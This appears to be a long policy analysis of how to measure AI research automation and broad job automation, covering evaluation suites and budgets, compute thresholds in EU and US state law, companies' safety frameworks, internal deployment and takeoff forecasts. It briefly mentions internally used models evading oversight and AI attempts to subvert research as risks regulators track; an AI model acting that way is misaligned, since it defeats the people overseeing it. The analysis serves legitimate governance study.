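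Testing for research automation has to come before internal use because a model can start contributing to AI research as soon as the company's own staff get it, which may be well before the public does. By the time of public release, it may already have helped design its successor. Outside testing is now often scheduled around the public release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its early findings led OpenAI to supply a variant with stronger safeguards, so even a short test can change what a company does. But a research automation suite run on the same timetable could come weeks after internal use began.

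A company might resist withholding every new model from its researchers for 18 days. It could start with a few days of checkable tasks and, if the results were close to the previous model's, allow limited use while evaluators finished the longer projects. Evaluators should test every model that a company plans to give its researchers, and repeat the test after a major change to the tools or computing power available to the company's agents.

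### A suite for ordinary work

To measure automation across the economy, the tasks should represent the work people are paid to do. Evaluators could sample occupations in proportion to their total wages, then sample tasks in proportion to the time people spend on them. Suppose one occupation earns $90 billion a year and another earns $10 billion, and AI completes 20% of the tasks in the first and 80% in the second. Counting the occupations equally gives an average of 50%, but weighting them by wages gives 26%.

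Reliability matters more here than the hardest task a model can do. An AI with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The suite should therefore use whole jobs, with unclear requests and changes of plan, and count how many an employer would accept without corrections. It should also record the cost of checking the work.

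A suite that measures AI's share of all work should keep its tasks as difficult as ordinary work, even as AI improves. If it replaced every solved task with a harder one, its score could stay flat while AI took over more jobs. Evaluators can save money by counting solved tasks as passed and rerunning them only occasionally. Epoch AI was still right to remove the chart task, because its test measures what its staff still have to do.

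Testing twice a year is probably enough, because firms take time to adopt new systems. Evaluators should use models and tools that ordinary employers can buy. They can publish most of the tasks so that employers and unions can judge whether they are realistic, and keep the rest secret to check whether companies have trained models on the published ones.

| | Research suite | Work suite |
|---|---|---|
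| Tasks | Engineering, experiments, open-ended projects, choosing ideas | Whole jobs sampled by wage share |
| Difficulty | At the limit of current models | The same as in ordinary employment |
| Model | The strongest internal model with the company's best tools | Models and tools on public sale |
| Timing | Before internal use of each major model | Twice a year |
| Secrecy | Nearly all tasks secret | Most tasks public |
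| Main reading | Progress on open-ended research; cost of a fixed result | Share of jobs an employer would accept |
| Decisions it informs | Security and limits on internal use | Retraining, unemployment support and other labour and social policy |

### Dividing a fixed budget

The following split of $2 million for one year is only an illustration. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expected its grants for research on capability evaluations to typically range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years, and the total here falls within that range.

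We assume one open-ended research project costs $12,000 per model: $3,000 for using the model, $3,000 for chips and $6,000 for 40 hours of expert preparation and grading. At the same hourly rate, a comparison between two proposals costs about $150, because the TASTE researchers spent about 90 hours producing 92 usable pairs. Buying a finished work project costs $650. Having a model attempt it costs $150, and three evaluators cost another $150.

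| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, software and coding tasks for both suites | Fixed | $400,000 |
| Open-ended research | 12 projects × 6 models × $12,000 | $864,000 |
| Judging proposals | 1,000 pairs × $150 | $150,000 |
| Buying work projects | 300 × $650 | $195,000 |
| Running and judging work projects | 300 × 2 models × 2 rounds × $300 | $360,000 |
| Reserve | | $31,000 |

The 12 research projects take about half the budget but give far less precise results than the 300 work projects. At a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points for research and 6 for work. Grading each stage of a research project separately would give more information for little extra money.

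Spending the whole budget on one suite would reduce its margin of error by only a few points. Without the work suite, evaluators could afford 19 research projects per model instead of 12, which would reduce the margin from 28 points to 22. Without the research suite, they could run nearly three times as many work projects, which would reduce the margin from 6 points to 3. With only one suite, they also couldn't tell a narrow acceleration from a general one. An evaluator who worried mainly about losing control of AI could instead keep both suites but test ordinary work only once a year, saving $180,000, enough for 15 more research runs.

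## Compute thresholds and other triggers for action

A trigger is an indicator with an agreed threshold. Once the indicator crosses that threshold, a company or government has to do something it could otherwise put off. The threshold needs a safety margin, because measurements contain errors and people take time to respond.

The threshold for action may have to be far below the capability that the company is preparing for. Suppose a company wants stronger security in place before its AI can do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours). It tests its models every three months, takes a month to run the tests and decide, and then needs six months to build the security. If a model reaches the threshold just after a test, the company will be ready ten months later. At the doubling time since 2023 (131 days), the time horizon grows fivefold in ten months, so the threshold has to be about 33 hours.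 Inaccurate human timings could make the measured horizon 2.3 times too short, and allowing for that lowers the threshold to about 15 hours. With the same allowance, the faster growth rate since 2024 would lower it to 7 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had passed by early 2026.

### Training compute in law

Current AI laws base their triggers on the number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test.

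| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every provider of a model above the line | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; reduce serious risks; protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report before each release | The same, and register with the state every two years |
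| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two states' laws as they stood in January and found their rules on companies' internal use of AI nearly identical. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027.

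Exceeding the European threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. California's law allows neither, but it counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the first stage of training. Counting the later stages matters more each year, as companies spend more on them.

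### How a fixed line goes out of date

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a model below a compute threshold can be as capable as one above it. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and shows how many operations an equally capable model would need later.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | After one year | After two years |
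|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 9.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6.3 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 |

The rates come from the discussion of what could hold back the research loop, except for 6.3, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months. At threefold a year, matching a model that California's law covers today would take only about as much compute as the EU's lower threshold in two years. At tenfold, this would happen in one year. The first row uses the lowest estimate, which covers gains that don't depend on the scale of training. If that figure is right for small developers, they will catch up much more slowly than the leading companies advance, and the threshold will remain effective for decades.

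Whether a compute threshold needs to change over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to identify the few companies with the strongest models, a fixed threshold works for a long time, because those companies keep using more compute. If they want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. It would soon cover small firms and universities, most of whose models are harmless.

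Legislators expected that the thresholds might need updating. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But a yearly review would start with a threshold already 3 to 10 times too high on the middle and upper estimates, and the legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

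Another solution is to measure a result of training instead of the compute used. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and equals e raised to the pretraining loss. If the loss falls from 1.8 to 1.7, perplexity falls from about 6.0 to 5.5. This is true whether the cause is better algorithms or more chips, so algorithmic progress doesn't weaken a perplexity threshold.

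Companies' perplexity figures would be comparable only if they tested on the same secret text and split it into tokens in the same way. Like pretraining loss, perplexity leaves out what a model learns in later training.

### Triggers for research automation

If AI research automation drives the change, a training-compute threshold could miss it completely. In the timetable based on Chan, Winter and colleagues' figures, software becomes about 500 times better in 17 months on a fixed stock of chips. A company could make all of that progress without using more operations to train a model than it does today. It could also keep its best models for its own researchers, so that duties tied to a public release never applied.

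The quantities to watch would then be the computing a company spends on experiments and on running AI as researchers. A law might require an outside assessment once AI researchers used more than 10% of a company's research computing. OpenAI reported in July that the share going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which is tenfold a quarter. At that rate, a company could report 1% in one quarter and reach the 10% threshold by the next. Monthly reports or a threshold much closer to 1% would be safer.

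Such a trigger would also need careful definitions. A company could classify the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training, as an experiment or as running a model. If only one of these categories counted towards the threshold, companies would have a reason to use the others.

The duty that a trigger imposes has to be as broad as the trigger itself. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, its researchers moved most of the affected computing to other models. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with computing affected by new controls. A safeguard for one dangerous model can work well even if the computing moves, but a measure meant to slow research as a whole would achieve little unless it covered all of the company's models.

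### Inference capacity and the number of AI workers

If AI matters mostly because it does ordinary work, the total capacity to run models (inference capacity) is more relevant than the size of any training run. It limits how many AI workers there can be. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) worked out this limit for one company in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

Chan, Winter and colleagues used the same method for their figure of 20 million researchers at OpenAI. It depends heavily on the tokens needed for a day's work:

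| Tokens for one day of human work | AI workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 5 million | 2 million |
| 500 million | 20,000 |

The first three rows cover the range that Chan, Winter and colleagues consider plausible, and the last is an example of work that needs far more thought. Twenty million workers from one company would equal about 12% of the US labour force. Yet unemployment is only 4.0%, so a shortage of chips can't be the main reason AI hasn't replaced more people.

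Inference capacity therefore limits how much work AI can do, but the current limit is too high to give much warning. It would be more informative if the new tasks AI became able to do needed hundreds of times as many tokens. A government could then see from the supply of chips that AI still couldn't replace workers on a large scale, however good its test scores were. To find out whether tasks need that many tokens, the government would have to record how many AI uses to complete a whole job, as well as the number of chips.

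Epoch AI, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by that factor in the year to mid-2026, and expects growth to slow. At 4.6× a year, the range between 2 million and 200 million workers equals about three years of growth. Because of this uncertainty, a government that set a trigger at some number of AI workers could reach it three years earlier or later than planned.

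A threshold based on the number of chips would also become outdated, perhaps faster than one based on training compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. If software alone produced gains that large, the same chips could run 100 times as many AI workers after about two years at the lower rate or eight months at the higher one, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

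One practical advantage of tracking inference capacity is that outsiders can estimate the total without asking AI companies, because chips and data centres are large and expensive and need power. But outsiders can't see whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to do research.

### What the AI companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds for AI research. The definitions below are shortened but keep the conditions that determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

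| Threshold | Line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work, with outside review |
| OpenAI: High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
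| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind: automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | Stronger security still |

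In all three cases, the company itself decides whether it has crossed the line.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, defines its terms most precisely. "Competitive cost" means within a factor of five. Progress has doubled if the company observes or expects a rate twice what it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. For example, if computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubled progress would mean two years' gains in one year, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough on its own.

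Anthropic writes in the policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one does, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and systematically test how its models behave. It recommends that the whole industry go further. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team couldn't steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. But Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

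This is a large change from a year earlier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. The policy's lower research threshold was also much easier to reach, since AI only had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic introduced the new approach in February 2026, reasoning that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It issued five versions of the policy between then and July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the research threshold among the changes since the previous report. Frequent revision is understandable in a field that moves this fast, but it also lets a company change a threshold as its models approach it.

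*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had warned only that it might do so imminently. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy covers expected progress as well as progress already observed.

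If Anthropic's models of 15 July were already past the line, as METR found plausible, the decision came 17 weeks late. The trigger also requires little action automatically. Under the policy, Anthropic must now obtain a full outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has important parts missing from the public version. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training or to withhold the model from its own researchers.

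#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability, which are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Its Critical threshold has the strictest consequence in the table, but critics doubt that this consequence would take effect in time.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three objections to the part about speed:

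- It comes too late. Seven months of progress at five times the old pace adds up to 35 months, so nearly three years' worth of progress would have happened before the company had to stop.
- OpenAI judges it alone. Self-improvement was the only one of the three abilities for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluator.
- Nobody can measure it reliably, because the framework doesn't define a generation of progress or how many months count as "several".

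The first objection is strong, but it applies to only one of the threshold's two conditions. OpenAI would also have to halt if it had built a superhuman AI research scientist, which could happen before any long period of faster progress. This condition is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed test for a superhuman researcher.

The essay proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. This trigger is clearer, but METR can't currently measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Two working months are about 333 hours, or 4.4 doublings above 16 hours. At recent rates, those doublings would take 13 to 19 months, and testers would need to have many month-long tasks ready by then.

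OpenAI may soon change the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, when it also disclosed that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Separate safeguards suit research automation better than a single check before release, because the danger may begin during research.

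OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting its legal duties. Its scope depends on the compute thresholds in the law, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* depends on what models can do. So a highly efficient model might fall outside the legal framework and still count as dangerous under the voluntary one.

#### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, adds a safety margin by having evaluators set an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level. The threshold is low enough that a model should trigger the alert in one round of testing before it can reach the dangerous level by the next. The reasoning is the same as in the example with the 167-hour task, and it works only if evaluators test more often when progress speeds up.

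The same version extended the company's safety reviews, which had concentrated on public releases, to large internal deployments of models that reach the research thresholds. However, the phrase "substantially faster than in the past" remains vague. Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration and an increase of 50% could all qualify.

### Why no company has a threshold for the wider economy

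None of these frameworks has a threshold for AI doing ordinary work across the economy. The closest is Anthropic's research threshold, which in principle covers research in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. But this is still research rather than ordinary work, and for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

Anthropic gives three reasons for that choice. AI research probably suits AI's current strengths, it is easier to assess than other fields, and automating it could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. The last reason summarizes the research-first view. Anthropic addresses less catastrophic effects through its usage rules and its research on society.

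OpenAI's criteria exclude job losses more directly. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm would be severe, measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Unemployment that rose over several years would probably fail the last test, even if it cost far more than the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe. California's law similarly defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property.

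An AI company can refuse to release a model that helps people make weapons, but it can't run a retraining programme or pay unemployment benefits. Governments are responsible for those, and some already have triggers for them. In the United States, for example, states must extend unemployment benefits when the share of insured workers claiming them reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its level in the same period of the previous two years.

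That trigger takes effect only after people have lost their jobs. A government that expected broad automation could add an earlier one, such as a sustained fall in the hiring of beginners in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI. At first, it could require only a mild response, such as preparing a retraining budget, so that a false alarm would do little harm. If Erdil and Barnett are right that disruption at work will come first, the lack of an early trigger is serious, because none of the companies' triggers would detect that disruption.

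### Models that never leave the company

Research automation happens inside companies, where the law is weakest, though the states' laws cover internal use to some extent. They require large developers to explain how they assess the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary of such risks every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

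Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively". In August, OpenAI's researchers had agents do 3.1 days of work for every day they worked themselves, which presumably qualifies. A company at a tenth of that level could argue that it was still experimenting.

Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February, with new training, tools and uses. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change was large. The quarterly summary omits the underlying test results, and regulators cannot check it.

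Researchers dispute whether the EU's law covers internal use at all. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that most internal research agents would qualify once the company connects a model to its tools and infrastructure. They also think that speeding up commercial AI development falls outside the law's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo (2025) sets out arguments on both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and regards the question as open.

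Even on the broader reading, European regulators would learn little about models that companies keep in-house. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice write a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. For an in-house model, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the government demand a company's code, training data and model, which is much more than the states can demand. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the company, so its ban on deploying models that don't comply could never apply to a model used only internally. Officials would also have to know that a model existed before they could ask for it. New York's register helps them find the companies, but not the models.

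### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want governments to require standard reports on AI research automation. The reports would include the information needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely or has begun, and how well people oversee the AI doing the research. Most of the figures are the company records described earlier, such as how research spending is divided and what share of advances comes from AI.

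They suggest that governments consider going beyond reports. Independent testers could evaluate models before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies, as US nuclear regulators do at power plants. Governments could also limit how much models' abilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. The strictest rules would apply to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold of it. This avoids the problem of compute thresholds becoming less useful over time, but someone would have to choose the test and keep it difficult enough.

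Publishing everything would expose trade secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues identify four measures that suit confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of computing, and computing's share of research spending. Governments could receive these as industry-wide totals, which would show the general trend but could hide one company pulling far ahead, the case a regulator would most want to know about.

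OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a US federal law, would make companies track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. Independent auditors would check every year whether large developers followed their safety frameworks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI, would test the most capable models before public release. Outside assessors would also regularly review companies above certain capability thresholds, including their internal use of AI.

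CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. Companies would then have one set of rules, but the quarterly summaries of internal risks that states require would end unless Congress included them in the federal law. OpenAI's list of minimum requirements doesn't mention them.

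The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan presents duties as a list, although the most important ones depend on earlier steps that the plan leaves unstated. Measurement is an example. OpenAI accepts that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards self-improvement, and wants CAISI to develop one urgently. Until it does, one company could report agent workdays and another the share of work that AI leads, and regulators could not tell which was further ahead. That is a reason to agree on a few simple figures first, rather than wait for a perfect measure.

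*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, also objects that nobody knows what should happen if a test finds a model too dangerous to deploy. The plan includes a test and a threshold but doesn't require any specific action when a model crosses it. OpenAI would answer that elected governments should decide what to do once they have better information. This is reasonable if progress is slow, but during an intelligence explosion, AI might advance by several generations before governments decide.

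Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* focuses on verification. It compares AI companies' disclosures with the accounts of a public company such as Walmart, which investors trust largely because auditors check them. Existing AI laws require companies to publish safety plans but don't assign anyone to check that the companies follow them. OpenAI's yearly audits would partly fix this, though a yearly check is infrequent if models change every few weeks.

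Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry that a government with the power to pause AI research might use it to slow every company except a favoured one, and that even fair rules would delay medical and other benefits. Reporting requirements carry much less of this risk, so governments could introduce them first and at a lower threshold.

The companies have started to discuss limits as well as reports. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up, according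 to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such a limit would require tests that can still measure how far a model is ahead of the best people, and METR is already short of tasks hard enough for current models.

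## What each indicator says about takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from a given level of ability or economic effect to a much higher one. Research automation and broad automation suggest different speeds, but many forecasts that seem to disagree are about different transitions.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Forecasters have used at least four kinds of start and end point:

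| What the forecast measures | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can do all of a leading company's coding | AI far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental work |
| Share of tasks | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do 100% of tasks |
| Pace of progress | AI does all AI research | One year later, counting how many years of ordinary progress fitted in |
| Economic growth | Output grows by 5% a year | Output grows by 30% a year |

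The AI Futures Project uses the first pair. Its starting point is an Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The end point is superintelligence, when AI's lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional. The last row combines the 5% in Erdil's forecast with the 30% that Potlogea and Ho call explosive.

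The measures based on ability are roughly convertible. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had a median of eight months between a superhuman coder and a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this step equals about six years of progress at recent rates, and that the scenario's next five months contain perhaps four more years' worth, for a total of about ten years of progress in 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than this.

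There is no similar conversion between ability and economic growth. Suppose AI companies automate coding in January 2028 and reach superintelligence a year later, but growth doesn't pass 5% until 2031 or 30% until 2035. Forecasts of a one-year takeoff in ability and a four-year takeoff in growth would both be right.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model forecasts effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do every task. He then estimated how much less it would need to do 20% of them.

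Takeoff speed depends largely on the gap between the effective compute needed for 20% automation and that needed for full automation. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years, or two if AI raises average growth to a hundredfold a year.

Davidson's model represents research automation as the share of software and hardware research tasks that AI can do, and the wider economy through spending on chips. With his original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

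### From AI 2027 to the latest model

One of the timelines models behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. After that, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this with a three-stage model: AI automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without human researchers. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting less help from partly automated research, and another came from counting the computing power that experiments need, so better modelling changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

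Takeoff also became slower. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Doublings still got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

The results depend heavily on a few inputs:

| Input | Change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon in *AI 2027* | From accelerating to steadily exponential | Superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to September 2028 |
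| Time horizon needed to automate coding, at 80% reliability | From 1 year to 125 years | Automated Coder moves from October 2028 to December 2029 |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | From 3.0 to 2.1 on the model's scale | Takeoff lengthens from 1 year to 1.75 years |
| Hardware and economy-wide automation, added mainly by judgement | From left out to included | Chance of takeoff within three years rises from 43% to 60% |

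The second and third rows come from an AI Futures Project discussion of why two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, disagree. Research taste is by far the most important input for takeoff speed, but evaluators have little good data on it. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions that can be checked. But the newest models scored near or below chance on TASTE's research proposals.

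The last row is the clearest estimate of what wider automation adds. Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of a takeoff within three years by 17 percentage points, mostly because AI might also automate chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised his estimate for a takeoff within one year by only four points, from 26% to 30%. In his view, broad automation could speed up a takeoff that would otherwise be slow, but would contribute little to a very fast one.

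METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on the time horizon. Changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33.

### Uplift and revenue as inputs

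The latest version, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, can set the date for automated coding from the time horizon, coding uplift, or AI companies' revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters trust uplift most because the uplift that full automation would bring is clearer than the time horizon it would require.

A simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. Changing one number at a time gives these dates, counting from August 2026:

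| Changed value | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Full automation needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The top of the range METR found in a trial was an uplift of 1.2, though METR thought the estimate was biased downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in a survey. Using the survey figure instead of the trial figure changes this forecast by about 20 months.

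Revenue is the only one of the three inputs that measures use outside AI companies. So far, it has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But the model uses revenue to predict when AI will automate coding, not when it will automate other work.

Extrapolating AI revenue to the size of the world economy gives very unstable dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* extrapolated Anthropic's revenue growth from a few months of 2026 and reached world output in early 2028. Neither calculation is a serious forecast of the economy, but revenue growth affects how many chips AI companies can buy.

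The three inputs gave similar dates for automated coding, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the settings for all three, and they admit they might have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

The August version also accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It still leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, corrects for this by limiting takeoff to two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause or a new law could make them wrong even if the model is right.

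### What surveys of experts add

Surveys include people who don't build these models, but most ask when AI will reach some level and not how fast it will improve afterwards:

| Forecasters | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI academics, 2023 | When will machines outperform people at every possible task? | Median of 2047 |
| The same academics | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | Median of 2116 |
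| Metaculus and Manifold forecasting sites, late 2025 | When will artificial general intelligence arrive? | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi combined, May 2026 | The same | Median of 2031; 80% range from 2027 to 2043 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | When will an Automated Coder arrive? | 60% chance by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The 69-year gap between the academics' two answers mostly shows how much the answer depends on the wording, and isn't a forecast of a slow takeoff. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. The survey also predates reasoning models and useful coding agents.

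The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more promising because it repeats its questions. Mogensen and Stockton mention a question about whether AI will be able to plan a real-world event. To measure takeoff speed, the panel could ask the same people for two dates, such as when AI will lead most AI research and when economic growth will pass 5%.

### Why an acceleration is hard to see

The early signs of a software intelligence explosion could be small. In the growth equation, with the central exponent of 0.39, the first three doublings of software quality take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. The total is just over 10.5 months, compared with 13.5 if every doubling took 4.5 months.

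After ten and a half months, software would be 8 times as good, compared with about 5.1 times as good at a steady pace. The difference is a factor of 1.6, or about two-thirds of a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so the acceleration would add only about 3 points.

A 3-point gain is within the usual margin of error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 and Gemini 3 Pro one of 151.5 to 158.4. A training run about 60% larger than expected would also add 3 points, even if software progress did not accelerate. Testing more models reduces the random error, but not errors that affect every model, such as benchmarks that have become too easy.

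Epoch AI's early method for detecting accelerations assumes that the trend changes on a single date. In a feedback loop, every doubling is a little shorter than the last, so there may be no such date.

### The limits of detection

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly an observer with nearly perfect information could detect that progress is accelerating. In the model, improvements arrive at random, and each makes the next one likely to arrive sooner. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial pace and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

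The result depends on how large the improvements are. The last two columns show how long remains until the equation reaches infinity.

| Each improvement makes software | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | 90% range for months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
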